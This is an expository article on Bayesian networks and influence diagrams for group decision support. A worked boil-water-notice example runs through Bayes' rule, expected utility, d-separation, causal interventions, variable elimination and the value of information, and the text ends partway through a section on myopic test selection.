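# Bayesian networks for decision support: agreeing on the structure and computing expected utilities

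## The basic ideas: a decision, its uncertainties and a graph

A Bayesian network is a graph whose nodes are uncertain quantities and whose arrows show which quantities depend directly on which others. Following the arrows never leads back to the same node. Each node has a table of probabilities, with a row for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. Engineers use these networks to find faults in equipment, and groups of experts use them to pool their knowledge before making a decision. Once someone adds the available options and a score for each outcome, a computer can work out which option has the highest average score. Bayesian networks are also called belief networks and causal probabilistic networks, among other names.

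Suppose two tests of a town's water supply have come back positive for bacteria, and the council must decide whether to issue a boil-water notice. Heavy rain in the hills (R) can wash bacteria into the reservoir and so cause contamination (C). Contamination makes a positive result more likely on Test 1 and on Test 2, and sends people to the clinic with stomach complaints (V). A seasonal virus (F) also sends people to the clinic. The graph therefore has arrows from R to C, from C to each test, and from both C and F to V. A node is a parent of any node its arrows point to, so R is the parent of C, and C and F are the parents of V. The structure consists of the nodes and arrows, without any numbers.

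The council's advisers supply these figures:

| Event | Given | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | nothing further | 0.2 |
| Contamination | heavy rain | 0.3 |
| Contamination | no heavy rain | 0.05 |
| Positive result (either test) | contamination | 0.9 |
| Positive result (either test) | clean water | 0.2 |

The two rows for contamination form that node's conditional probability table. The virus and the clinic visits need tables too, but the clinic has not yet reported its visits, so the council cannot use them to judge whether the water is contaminated. The council also has no reading from the rain gauge in the hills, so it has only two test results and the table above to work with.

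### Belief, evidence and Bayes' rule

The 0.2 for heavy rain is a degree of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) separates this sense of probability from two others: the support that a body of evidence lends to a claim, and a physical feature of the world that exists whatever anyone thinks, such as the tendency of a radium atom to decay. The water in the reservoir is already either contaminated or clean, but the council doesn't know which, so it uses a probability to measure how confident it is that the water is contaminated. Records can inform these numbers. If heavy rain fell on one day in five in past seasons, 0.2 is a sensible degree of belief in heavy rain today.

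The axioms of probability put only loose limits on such beliefs. Probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, and if two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other does is the sum of their probabilities. Rules like these leave the starting probabilities almost entirely open, so two experts can both obey them and still disagree. In *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, Shachter makes the personal element explicit by attaching to every network a symbol for the decision-maker's background information at that moment, including her biases and life experience.

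A conditional probability is the probability of one thing in the light of another. By the usual definition it is the probability that both hold, divided by the probability of the thing given:

P(C | R) = P(C and R) / P(R) = 0.06 / 0.2 = 0.3

Experts usually supply the 0.3 directly and let the 0.06 follow from it. Adding the two routes to contamination gives its overall probability before any test:

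P(C) = 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.1

The laboratory can say how often its test comes back positive when the water is contaminated. The council needs the reverse, the probability of contamination when the test has come back positive. Most updating in these networks runs this way, from an observed effect back to its cause, as Shachter points out, partly because people find it more natural to build the graph from causes to effects. Bayes' rule does the reversal. For one positive result:

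P(C | positive) = P(positive | C) × P(C) / P(positive) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.27 = 1/3

Out of 1,000 days like this one, the council expects the water to be contaminated on 100, and the test comes back positive on 90 of those. It also comes back positive on 180 of the 900 clean days. The water is therefore contaminated on 90 of the 270 positive days, or one in three. Although the test catches nine contaminated days in ten, false positives outnumber true ones because the test also comes back positive on one clean day in five, and clean days are nine times as common as contaminated ones. One positive result still raises the probability of contamination from 0.1 to 0.33.

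### Costs, utilities and the point where a notice pays

Whether one in three is high enough depends on the loss from each outcome. On a scale that covers the trouble to households and businesses, issuing a notice brings a loss of 50 whether or not the water is contaminated. Without a notice, the loss is 100 if the water is contaminated and 0 if it is clean. The flat 50 is a simplification based on the assumption that a notice protects everybody, so contamination adds no further harm once the notice is out.

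A utility is a number for how good an outcome is, with higher numbers for outcomes that the decision-maker prefers. Here the utilities are the costs with a minus sign: −50, −100 and 0. The expected utility of an option is the average of its utilities, each weighted by the probability of its outcome. For the two options:

EU(notice) = −50

EU(no notice) = P(C) × (−100) + (1 − P(C)) × 0 = −100 × P(C)

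Issuing the notice has the higher expected utility when 100 × P(C) is more than 50, that is, when the probability of contamination exceeds 0.5. Before any test, the expected loss without a notice is 10. After one positive result it rises to about 33, which is still below 50, so the council should hold off on issuing the notice.

The threshold is the cost of a notice divided by the cost of unprotected contamination. A council that put the cost of unprotected contamination at 200 would have a threshold of 0.25 and would act on a single positive test, so the 50 and the 100 deserve as much argument as the probabilities. By placing the notice halfway between the best outcome and the worst, the council treats a notice as exactly as bad as a fair coin toss between clean water with no notice and unprotected contamination. If the members would much rather issue a notice than face that coin toss, 50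 is too high a cost for the notice.

Only such comparisons matter, and the scale of the utilities is arbitrary. Doubling all the utilities, or adding 10 to each, does not change how the options rank, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit does not change which of two days is warmer.

### Why expected utility is the usual standard

Nothing so far explains why a council that faces this choice once should care about an average. An older argument appeals to the long run, in which people who maximise expected utility come out ahead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) reports that arguments of this type have fallen somewhat out of favour. Another argument starts from preferences between gambles. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions ranks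 gambles as if by expected utility, for some set of utilities:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she ranks a first gamble at least as high as a second, and the second at least as high as a third, she ranks the first at least as high as the third.
- Continuity: for any gamble that lies between a better and a worse one, some mixture of the better and the worse is exactly as good to her. The council's coin is a case of this.
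- Independence: her preference between two gambles does not change when somebody mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with the same third gamble.

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the result to cases where the probabilities are not given. He derived both the utilities and the degrees of belief from a somewhat longer list of conditions. Under these theorems, a person who rejects expected utility has to reject at least one of the conditions, each of which looks reasonable by itself. The encyclopedia also cites a 1988 proof by the economist Peter Hammond that people who depart from expected utility will, over a series of choices, either become inconsistent or stop judging acts by their consequences alone.

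Expected utility is still debated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it the prevailing theory and sets out four challenges to it: infinite value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Infinite value is hardly relevant to a boil-water notice, but the other three are. A member may refuse to put illness and lost trade on one scale, may be willing to say only that the probability of heavy rain is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.3, or may want to give the worst outcome more weight than its probability warrants. Rival theories exist for all of these cases. Expected utility theory is also a standard for how to choose and a poor description of how people do choose, since typical individuals depart from it. Most importantly for a group, the theorems concern one decision-maker with one set of preferences. A council whose advisers hold different probabilities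 must find some way to settle or combine them before it can use the formula.

### Where the diagrams came from

Decision analysts, who advise firms and governments on choices like this, had the rule well before they had a compact way to write a problem down. Their standard tool was the decision tree, which gives every sequence of choices and events its own branch. The six yes-or-no quantities in the council's problem already make 64 branches for each option. Howard, Matheson and colleagues (2006), in *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*, recall a problem in 1973 with far too many scenarios for a tree. They were modelling political conflicts in the Persian Gulf to measure the value of information that the US Defense Intelligence Agency collected. They developed the influence diagram, a Bayesian network with added nodes for decisions and utilities, to get smaller trees and fewer probabilities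 to assess, and found that it also helped analysts, experts and policy makers talk to one another. The original paper by Ronald Howard and James Matheson remained a technical report from 1981 until a journal printed it in 2005, with an introduction by Horvitz (2005), *From the Guest Editor…*. In artificial intelligence, Bayesian networks came from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's search for a model of how readers combine what they expect a text to mean with the marks on the page. Pearl (2011), in *Bayesian Networks*, an encyclopedia entry that he wrote in 1997, dates this work to the late 1970s. The networks could reason both from causes to effects and back again, which was difficult for the expert systems of the early 1980s, programs built from if-then rules. A rule such as "two positive tests, issue a notice" also takes no account of how the laboratory took its samples. Eric Horvitz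 of Microsoft Research later recalled in Communications of the ACM that only a minority in the field favoured probability in 1985. In his 2005 note *Influence Diagrams*, Pearl, who has an interest in the comparison, argues that the analysts' diagrams had only a mild effect on automated reasoning because they first appeared without a formal account of independence or efficient methods of calculation, while Bayesian networks had both from the start. The two traditions have long been merged in practice, and Shachter treats both kinds of diagram within one framework.

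### Two experts, two graphs

The council's two experts accept every number in the table but disagree about how technicians sampled the water. One believes that they drew two separate samples, so the first result gives no further information about the second once we know whether the water is contaminated. She therefore draws no arrow between the tests (Graph A). The other believes that the laboratory tested one sample twice, so a dirty bottle that spoiled the first result would also have spoiled the second. He keeps all of her arrows and adds one from Test 1 to Test 2 (Graph B).

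An arrow does not specify how strong the dependence is. The second expert assumes the strongest possible dependence, in which Test 2 always repeats the result of Test 1, whether the water is contaminated or clean. This is consistent with the table, because Test 2 then has the same probability of a positive result as Test 1, which is 0.9 when the water is contaminated and 0.2 when it is clean. Checking the accuracy of each test separately therefore could not distinguish the two graphs. Only paired results from the two tests or a telephone call to the laboratory could do so, and in many real disputes about structure no such call is possible.

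The extra arrow changes the recommendation. After two positive results, the probability of contamination is above one half in Graph A but only one third in Graph B, the same as after a single positive test. The first expert should therefore recommend a notice, and the second should not.

Pearl (1985) gives some reason to consider the arrows before the numbers. In *Bayesian Networks*, an early paper on the method, he observes that people reluctant to estimate a conditional probability will normally say without hesitation whether two things are dependent once a third is known. He concludes that judgments of dependence are more basic than the numbers. He offers this as an observation about human reasoning and reports no experiment to support it. The council's experts fit his description in that each is sure about the arrow, but they still disagree about it.

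Shachter describes how a mistake of this type cost oil companies many extra millions of dollars. A model for bidding on contracts, which dates from 1956 and was accepted for many years, assumed that a company that knows its own bid learns nothing more about the contract's value from its competitors' bids. Graph B, with the second expert's numbers, likewise assumes that the second test adds nothing to the first. The bidding model's assumption was wrong for oil leases on the Gulf Coast. Each company had made its own imperfect estimate of the same oil field, so the bids resembled the separate samples of Graph A, and a rival's low bid was evidence that the field was worth less. A company that won an auction had probably bid too much, an effect now known as the winner's curse. Three analysts, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, found the error in 1971. Shachter finds it disturbing, in hindsight, that nobody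 had noticed for so long. He thinks that a graph makes such an assumption easier to see. This is plausible, but the oil companies' case cannot show that anyone would have found the error sooner with a graph.

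## What the arrows assert

### From judgments of irrelevance to a product of tables

Take the council's six quantities in order: rain (R), contamination (C), the two tests (T1 and T2), the virus (F) and clinic visits (V). The probability of any combination of their values is a product of six factors, one for each quantity given all the earlier ones:

P(R, C, T1, T2, F, V) = P(R) × P(C | R) × P(T1 | R, C) × P(T2 | R, C, T1) × P(F | R, C, T1, T2) × P(V | R, C, T1, T2, F)

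This factorization holds for any six quantities, so the council learns nothing about water from it. It also saves no work, because the factors still need 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 numbers, or 63 in all.

The saving comes when an expert goes down the order and picks out, for each quantity, the earlier ones that bear on it directly. Geiger and Pearl (2013), in *On the Logic of Causal Models*, a paper that they wrote in 1988, define a network by such a list. The quantities that the expert picks become the node's parents. By picking them she judges that, once we know the parents' values, the remaining earlier quantities tell us nothing more about the node. The council's first expert picks rain for contamination, contamination alone for each test, nothing for the virus, and contamination and the virus for clinic visits. Crossing out everything else leaves the factorisation of Graph A:

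P(R, C, T1, T2, F, V) = P(R) × P(C | R) × P(T1 | C) × P(T2 | C) × P(F) × P(V | C, F)

In every Bayesian network, the joint probability is the product of each node's probability given its parents. For example, the probability of heavy rain, contamination and two positive tests is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0486. In Graph B, the fourth factor is P(T2 | C, T1). With the second expert's numbers, this factor equals 1 after a positive first test, so the product is 0.054.

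| Node | Numbers without structure | Graph A | Graph B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Contamination | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Test 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Test 2 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Virus | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| Clinic visits | 32 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 63 | 12 | 14 |

The reduction grows quickly with the number of quantities. Specifying the joint distribution of twenty yes-or-no quantities takes 1,048,575 numbers without structure, but at most 80 if none of them has more than two parents.

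A node with many parents still needs a large table, because each extra yes-or-no parent doubles the table's size. With ten possible causes, a table for clinic visits would need 1,024 numbers. The noisy-OR model needs only ten, because it assumes that each cause has its own independent chance of failing to produce the effect and that the effect never occurs without a cause. In *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures* (2025), Drury, Barons and Smith consider this independence assumption usually too strong for real systems, and they let causes that interact share a small table. They tried this on a 24-number table for anxiety in *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation* (2025). Their model needed 14 numbers and differed from the true probabilities by 0.015 on average, while a model with fully independent causes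 needed 9 and differed by 0.023. Both errors are best cases, because they fitted the models to a table they already knew.

### The claims are in the missing arrows

An arrow permits a dependence without requiring one. The second expert could fill in his table for Test 2 so that the first result made no difference, and Graph B would then give the same probabilities as Graph A. Any probabilities that fit Graph A therefore also fit Graph B, but not the other way round. The first expert makes the stronger claim by leaving an arrow out. Six nodes have room for 15 arrows, and a graph that includes them all rules nothing out and needs all 63 numbers. Graph A has five arrows, which leaves ten pairs of nodes without an arrow, and someone could dispute each omission. A member who is unsure about an arrow should therefore include it and accept the larger table.

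The second expert could delete his arrow from C to T2 without changing any probability. In his numbers, Test 2 always repeats Test 1, so once we know the first result, knowing about contamination doesn't help us predict the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* describes a "minimality condition" that excludes such arrows. He still has a reason to keep the arrow, because he may later decide that two readings of the same sample can differ.

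### Chain, fork and collider

Three nodes in a row can be joined in three ways, which behave differently when we learn the value of the middle one.

Rain, contamination and Test 1 form a chain, R → C → T1. The probability of a positive test is 0.41 with heavy rain and 0.235 in dry weather. Once we know that the water is contaminated, the probability is 0.9 in any weather, because rain changes the probability of a positive test only by changing the probability of contamination.

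In Graph A the two tests form a fork, T1 ← C → T2. Before any results are in, Test 2 has a 0.27 probability of being positive. A positive Test 1 raises this to 0.43 because it makes contamination more likely. Here too, the link disappears once we know whether the water is contaminated. If it is, Test 2 has a 0.9 probability of being positive, whatever Test 1 showed.

Contamination (C) and the virus (F) both have arrows into clinic visits (V), C → V ← F. A node where two arrows meet like this is called a collider. Contamination and the virus are independent to begin with, but become dependent once the clinic reports. Suppose, for illustration, that the virus is in town with probability 0.2, and that visits rise if and only if the water is contaminated or the virus is in town. The probability of a rise is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. If the clinic reports a rise, the probability of contamination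 goes up from 0.1 to 0.1 / 0.28, or about 0.36. If a doctor then confirms the virus, the probability of contamination falls back to 0.1, because the virus is enough to explain the rise. This is called explaining away, and people often get it wrong.

Indirect evidence of a collider makes its causes dependent, just as observing the collider does. In Geiger and Pearl's example, rain and a broken pipe can each make a pavement wet. The two causes become dependent if we see the wet pavement or if we only hear that someone has slipped on it.

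### The d-separation rule

Larger graphs contain many such patterns end to end, and d-separation is the rule for combining them. A path between two nodes is any sequence of arrows that joins them, whichever way the arrows point. A set Z of known quantities blocks a path if at least one of these holds:

- The path passes through a node in Z that is not a collider on that path.
- The path passes through a collider, and neither the collider nor any of its descendants (the nodes that one can reach from it by following arrows) is in Z.

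If Z blocks every path between X and Y, it d-separates them, and X and Y are independent given Z.

We start with the question the experts dispute, which is whether the result of Test 1 gives any more information about Test 2 once we know whether the water is contaminated. In Graph A it doesn't. The only path between the tests is T1 ← C → T2, and C blocks it because C is not a collider on that path and we know its value. In Graph B it may, because the arrow from T1 to T2 is a second path, with no node in the middle that could block it.

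In both graphs, whether a rain gauge reading helps to predict the virus depends on what else the council knows. The path between them is R → C → V ← F, and the collider at V blocks it until the clinic reports on visits. If the clinic reports a rise, the path opens and dry weather becomes evidence for the virus, because it makes contaminated water a less likely explanation. If the council then learns the true state of the water, C blocks the path again.

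Thomas Verma proved in 1986 that the rule never yields a false independence if the expert's list is correct. Geiger and Pearl proved the converse, that the rule finds every independence that follows from the list. *Strong Completeness and Faithfulness in Bayesian Networks* (2013) shows that the converse still holds when every quantity has a finite number of values, as the council's do.

Particular numbers can still produce independences that the graph does not show, as with the second expert's copied results. This can also happen when two causal routes cancel out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a gene that codes for a protein but also suppresses another gene for the same protein, so that the protein's presence is independent of the gene's activity. So although the council can infer independence when every path is blocked, it cannot infer dependence from an open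 path alone.

### Reasoning about irrelevance before any numbers

All of this can be done without probabilities. Write X ⊥ Y | Z for "once we know Z, X tells us nothing more about Y", where each letter may stand for several quantities. Verma and Pearl (2013), in *Causal Networks*, also a paper from 1988, list four properties that most sensible notions of irrelevance share, the semigraphoid axioms:

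- Symmetry: if X ⊥ Y | Z, then Y ⊥ X | Z. If rain tells us nothing more about the test, the test tells us nothing more about rain.
- Decomposition: if X ⊥ (Y, W) | Z, then X ⊥ Y | Z. Whatever is irrelevant to two results together is irrelevant to each of them.
- Weak union: if X ⊥ (Y, W) | Z, then X ⊥ Y | (Z, W). Learning one of two irrelevant results does not make the other relevant.
- Contraction: if X ⊥ Y | Z and X ⊥ W | (Z, Y), then X ⊥ (Y, W) | Z. If one result is irrelevant, and a second is still irrelevant after we learn the first, then the two together are irrelevant.

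The converse of decomposition is false, because a variable can be independent of each of two others without being independent of the pair. If we toss two fair coins, learning one result doesn't change the probability that they match, but learning both lets us determine whether they do.

The council can use the axioms to find out where its experts agree. Both hold that R ⊥ T1 | C. The first expert also holds that T2 ⊥ (R, T1) | C, from which weak union and symmetry give R ⊥ T2 | (C, T1). The second expert accepts R ⊥ T2 | (C, T1) directly, since he draws no arrow from rain to Test 2. Contraction then gives R ⊥ (T1, T2) | C for both of them. If the council knew the state of the water, neither expert would need the rain gauge to predict the test results. The council can establish this before either expert has given any probabilities. An expert who found the conclusion absurd would know that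 something in his own list was wrong.

This works because d-separation requires only the four axioms. Verma and Pearl proved that if an irrelevance relation satisfies them, every independence that d-separation finds in the graph holds for that relation, even if the relation has nothing to do with probability. Their non-probabilistic examples come from databases. *A cubical formalisation of conditional independence, Bayesian conditioning, and Pearl's d-separation soundness* (Sargsyan, 2026) gives computer-checked proofs of the four axioms and of the soundness of d-separation. The soundness proofs cover any finite graph in a version about interventions, and the chain, the fork and the collider in the ordinary version.

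Milan Studený proved in 1992 that no finite list of rules like the four axioms is enough to derive every general law of probabilistic independence, as *Duality in Graphical Models* (2013) reports. This refuted a 1985 conjecture by Pearl and Azaria Paz that the four axioms were enough. Studený's result does not affect the council, because Geiger and Pearl's theorem covers any list that goes through the quantities in order and names the parents of each.

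A fifth rule, intersection, says that if X ⊥ Y | (Z, W) and X ⊥ W | (Z, Y), then X ⊥ (Y, W) | Z. Verma and Pearl restrict it to cases where no combination of values has probability zero, because it can fail otherwise. It fails for the second expert's copied results. Once he knows either test result, he learns nothing more about contamination from the other. Intersection would then imply that the two results together are irrelevant to contamination, but even one positive result makes contamination more likely.

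### When the direction of an arrow makes no difference

Suppose somebody draws the arrow between rain and contamination the wrong way round, from C to R. The network then requires P(C), which is 0.1, and the probability of heavy rain given each state of the water. By Bayes' rule, this is 0.06 / 0.1 = 0.6 if the water is contaminated and 0.14 / 0.9 ≈ 0.156 if it is clean. Since P(R) × P(C | R) = P(C) × P(R | C), every joint probability stays the same, and so do the independences and the council's decision about the notice.

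Two graphs with the same independences are Markov equivalent. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, give a simple test for this. The graphs must have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same colliders, counting only those whose two parents are not linked. *Algebraic implicitization techniques in the graphical models program* (2026) gives the same theorem in current vocabulary, with "skeleton" for the links and "v-structures" for these colliders. Reversing the arrow between R and C passes the test, but reversing only the arrow from C to Test 1 does not, because contamination would become a collider between rain and Test 1, making the two independent until we learned the state of the water.

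Equivalent graphs fit exactly the same sets of probabilities, so they cannot be told apart by any number of records. Graph A and Graph B have different links, so paired test results could settle the dispute between the council's experts. Within Graph B, the experts have no reason to argue about the direction of the new arrow between Test 1 and Test 2. Contamination is already linked to both tests, so reversing the arrow changes no independence.

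### Why some decisions need arrows that are causes

A boil-water notice does not change whether the water is contaminated. To decide whether to issue one, the council needs only the probability of contamination, which any equivalent graph can supply. Disinfecting the reservoir is different because it changes C.

To predict the effect of an act, the analyst removes the arrows into the node that the act controls, fixes the node's value and leaves all the other tables as they were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets this out as a change to the factorisation. For a disinfection that is certain to work, the factor P(C | R) drops out and C becomes "clean" everywhere else:

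P(R, T1, T2, F, V | do(C = clean)) = P(R) × P(T1 | clean) × P(T2 | clean) × P(F) × P(V | clean, F)

The "do" is Pearl's notation for an act as opposed to an observation. The probability of heavy rain stays at 0.2, as it should, because disinfecting the water doesn't affect the weather. In the reversed graph, no arrow enters C, so there is nothing to remove, and rain still depends on the state of the water. That graph wrongly gives 0.156 for heavy rain after disinfection, which is the correct probability when the council only observes that the water is clean.

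Graph B also fails this standard. If a clerk altered the first result in the records, the laboratory's second reading would stay the same, so the first test does not cause the second. A causal version would add a node for the contents of the shared bottle, with an arrow from contamination to that node and arrows from it to both tests. The second expert's direct arrow between the tests does no harm as long as the council only observes the results.

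Causal arrows also tend to make smaller networks, which is a reason to prefer them even when nobody plans to intervene. *Knowledge Engineering with Bayesian Networks*, a textbook chapter, advises modellers to start from causes for this reason, though it notes that the method does not require this. If the first expert had begun with the tests and worked back to contamination and then to rain, she would have had to add an arrow between the tests and specify 14 numbers instead of 12.

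### Do causes really leave these independences behind?

Reading the arrows as causes adds the assumption that, given its direct causes, each quantity is independent of everything except its own effects. This is the causal Markov condition. Papineau (2025) treats causal inference as resting on two principles, one for inferring causal connections from correlations and one for inferring the absence of causal connections from the absence of correlations. The Markov condition is the usual way to state the first. Pearl defends the condition with a theorem that it must hold if each quantity is a function of its direct causes and a random disturbance, and the disturbances are independent of one another.

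The philosopher Nancy Cartwright objects that some causes work by chance and produce their effects together. In her example, a chemical factory makes its product in eight attempts out of ten, and every success also yields a pollutant. The factory is the only common cause, and neither substance causes the other. If the two substances were independent given that the factory is running, they would appear together with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, but they appear together with probability 0.8.

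Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, reply that the example omits a step. They say the running factory may or may not trigger a reaction, and once we know whether it did, the product gives no further information about the pollutant. Cartwright answers that she never assumed such a step, and that the reaction might itself be a matter of chance. Hausman and Woodward also argue, more generally, that the condition is implicit in the idea that we can use causes to manipulate their effects, so nobody can reject one and keep the other. Cartwright (2007), in *From metaphysics to method*, contends that their premise is about testing whether a relation is causal, not about manipulation, and that their proof is invalid. Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, had already conceded gaps in the first version of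 the proof and rebuilt it. Cartwright also rejects the assumption that one can always change one mechanism without changing the others. This assumption matters to the council too, because traces of chlorine in a sample might interfere with the test.

A more practical defence of the condition is that people already rely on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of randomised trials. If a coin toss decides who receives a drug and those who receive it recover more often, we conclude that the drug works, and this inference uses a special case of the condition. Successful applications provide weaker support. *Should Causal Models always be Markovian* describes a medical program for finding the lumen, the open channel inside an organ. A version based on pure logic was right in 39% of cases and a Bayesian network in over 90%, but the comparison mainly shows the value of using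 probabilities at all.

For the council, the more likely problem is a node that is too coarse. "Contaminated" covers both a few bacteria and a great many. Suppose that half of all contaminations are light, with a 0.8 probability of a positive test, and half are heavy, with a probability of 1. The average is still 0.9. But a positive first test makes heavy contamination more likely, which raises the probability of a second positive from 0.9 to 0.82 / 0.9, or 0.911, even if technicians took two separate samples. Graph A is then strictly false, though the error hardly matters. Giving the node three values or adding an arrow between the tests would fix it.

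Adding an arrow from the product to the pollutant would also let the network reproduce every observed frequency in Cartwright's factory. But an analyst who reads that arrow as a cause will wrongly predict that pouring the product into its tank makes the pollutant appear in the other tank.

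## How expected utilities are computed from the network

### Adding the choice and the scores

The council's graph so far contains only uncertain quantities. To make it an influence diagram, someone has to add the council's choice and the utilities of the outcomes. *Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams* (Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy, 2010) uses ovals for uncertain quantities, rectangles for decisions and diamonds for utilities. The meaning of an arrow depends on where it ends. An arrow into an oval shows probabilistic dependence, as before. An arrow into a diamond shows that the utility depends on that quantity, and an arrow into a rectangle shows that the decision-maker will know the quantity's value when she chooses.

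The council's diagram needs one rectangle, D, for the decision whether to issue a notice, and one diamond, U, for the utility. The council has both test results before it meets, so T1 and T2 have arrows to D. The loss depends on whether the water is contaminated and whether there is a notice, so C and D have arrows to U. No arrow runs from C to D, because the council must choose without knowing whether the water is contaminated, and none runs from D to C, because a notice does not affect contamination. The council has no information from the rain gauge or the clinic, so R and V have no arrows to D.

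A policy assigns an option to every combination of values the decision-maker might see. Two tests have four combinations of results, so the council has 2⁴ = 16 possible policies, such as "issue a notice only if both tests are positive". Solving the diagram means finding the policy with the highest expected utility.

### Eliminating variables by hand

Let e stand for the evidence and x for the uncertain quantities that affect the utility. The expected utility of an option d is then

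EU(d | e) = Σₓ P(x | e, d) × U(x, d)

where Σₓ means "add up over all values of x". For the council, x is just the state of the water, so a notice still scores −50 and no notice scores −100 × P(C | e). The only thing left to find is P(C | e), the probability of contamination after two positive tests. A computer could list all 16 combinations of rain, contamination, virus and clinic visits, multiply six table entries for each, and add up the results. That takes 80 multiplications. Variable elimination gives the same answer with eight, by removing one quantity at a time. In Graph A the steps are:

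1. Drop V. Whatever the values of C and F, the probabilities of a rise and of no rise in clinic visits add up to 1, so V's table has no effect on the answer.
2. Drop F. With V gone, the virus appears only in its own table, which also adds up to 1.
3. Sum out R. This gives 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.1 for contaminated water and 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.9 for clean water.
4. Multiply in the two positive tests. Contaminated water gets 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081, and clean water gets 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.036.
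5. Divide by the total: 0.081 / 0.117 = 0.692.

In Graph B only the fourth step changes. The second positive result only repeats the first, so it multiplies both numbers by 1.

| | Graph A | Graph B |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated, two positive tests | 0.081 | 0.09 |
| Clean, two positive tests | 0.036 | 0.18 |
| P(C) after two positive tests | 0.692 | 0.333 |
| Expected utility of no notice | −69.2 | −33.3 |
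| Expected utility of a notice | −50 | −50 |
| Better option | Notice | No notice |

The difference is easier to see in odds. In their 1991 paper *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013) multiply the starting odds by a likelihood ratio for each independent piece of evidence. The odds of contamination start at 1 to 9, and a positive test multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. The council should act when the odds are better than even. One positive result brings them to 0.5, and a second independent one to 2.25. The second expert has only one independent piece of evidence, so his odds stay at 0.5.

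Programmers call V and F barren nodes. *An efficient mixed-integer linear programming formulation for solving influence diagrams* (Terho, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) lists their removal as a standard first step. A second standard step uses d-separation to find information that cannot affect the decision. If the second expert deletes his arrow from C to T2, which is consistent with his numbers, T1 blocks the only path between T2 and C. A program can then delete the arrow from T2 to D before using any probabilities.

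The council can also leave a number unspecified. Leonelli, Riccomagno and Smith (2017), in *A symbolic algebra for the computation of expected utilities*, note that the usual algorithms often require every probability and utility, and they work with symbols instead. Let r be the probability of heavy rain, so that P(C) = 0.05 + 0.25r before the tests. In Graph A, two positive results justify a notice if P(C) was above 0.047 before the tests. P(C) is at least 0.05 for any value of r, so the first expert should recommend a notice whatever she thinks about the rain. In Graph B, P(C) must have been above 0.18, which requires r to be above 0.53. A member who will say only that r is between 0.1 and 0.3 can therefore still decide after two positive results, because that whole range justifies a notice in Graph A and none of it does in Graph B.

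### What a test is worth

Now go back to the day before the tests. The probability of contamination is 0.1, and the best the council can do is to issue no notice, with an expected utility of −10. Is it worth testing the water at all? Dittmer and Jensen (2013), in *Myopic Value of Information in Influence Diagrams*, give the formula for the value of observing a quantity T before choosing:

VOI(T) = Σₜ P(t) × max_d EU(d | t) − max_d EU(d)

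The first part is the average utility if the council sees the result and then picks the best option. The second part is the utility of the best option without the result.

One test has no value for the council's decision. A positive result raises the probability of contamination to 0.33 and a negative one lowers it to 0.014, but the council issues no notice in either case. The council learns a good deal about the water from the test, but a result has value for a decision only if it could change the choice.

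Two separate tests, as in Graph A, can change it:

| Results | Probability | P(C) | Best option | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 0.117 | 0.692 | Notice | −50 |
| One positive | 0.306 | 0.059 | No notice | −5.9 |
| Both negative | 0.577 | 0.002 | No notice | −0.2 |

The average over the three rows is −7.75, so the pair of tests is worth 2.25. In Graph B the pair is worth 0, because the second result only repeats the first.

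No information about the water can be worth more than learning the true state of C. If the council knew it, it would issue a notice only on the one day in ten when the water is contaminated and lose 50, for an average of −5. That is 5 more than it would expect without the information, so no set of tests can be worth more than 5. *Value of Evidence on Influence Diagrams* (2013) describes the standard way to calculate this with a diagram, which is to add an arrow from the uncertain quantity to the decision, solve the diagram again and take the difference. The extra arrow can never lower the expected utility (*Efficient Value of Information Computation*, 2013), because the council could always ignore what it learned.

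However, the arrow has to make sense in time. Dittmer and Jensen give the example of a farmer who must decide in April whether to spray against a fungus. She cannot base that decision on the damage she observes in May, because the decision affects the damage. For the same reason, the council cannot base a notice on the clinic visits that follow it.

The value of an observation also depends on what the council already knows. Before any tests, the rain gauge is worth nothing, since even heavy rain raises the probability of contamination only to 0.3, which is too low to justify a notice. After two positive tests, the gauge's value depends on the graph. In Graph A, the probability of contamination would be 0.90 with heavy rain and 0.52 without. A notice is justified either way, so the gauge is still worth nothing. In Graph B, the probabilities are 0.66 and 0.19, and a reading of heavy rain would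 change the recommendation. The gauge is then worth 4.8, nearly as much as perfect knowledge was worth before the tests.

### Several decisions, solved from the last one

Somebody who judged the tests one at a time would never order any, since each is worth nothing by itself. Heckerman and colleagues call this analysis myopic because it values each test as if the decision-maker had to act immediately after seeing the result. Builders of expert systems used it because the number of possible test sequences grows exponentially. In 1991 there was little evidence on how much harm it does. Heckerman and colleagues cite one study, of a program for congenital heart disease, in which it made no significant difference to diagnostic accuracy. Their remedy, which would find the council's pair, is to rank the tests by individual net value and then calculate the value of the best two together, the best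 three, and so on. For long lists of tests, they approximate the total weight of the evidence by a bell curve.

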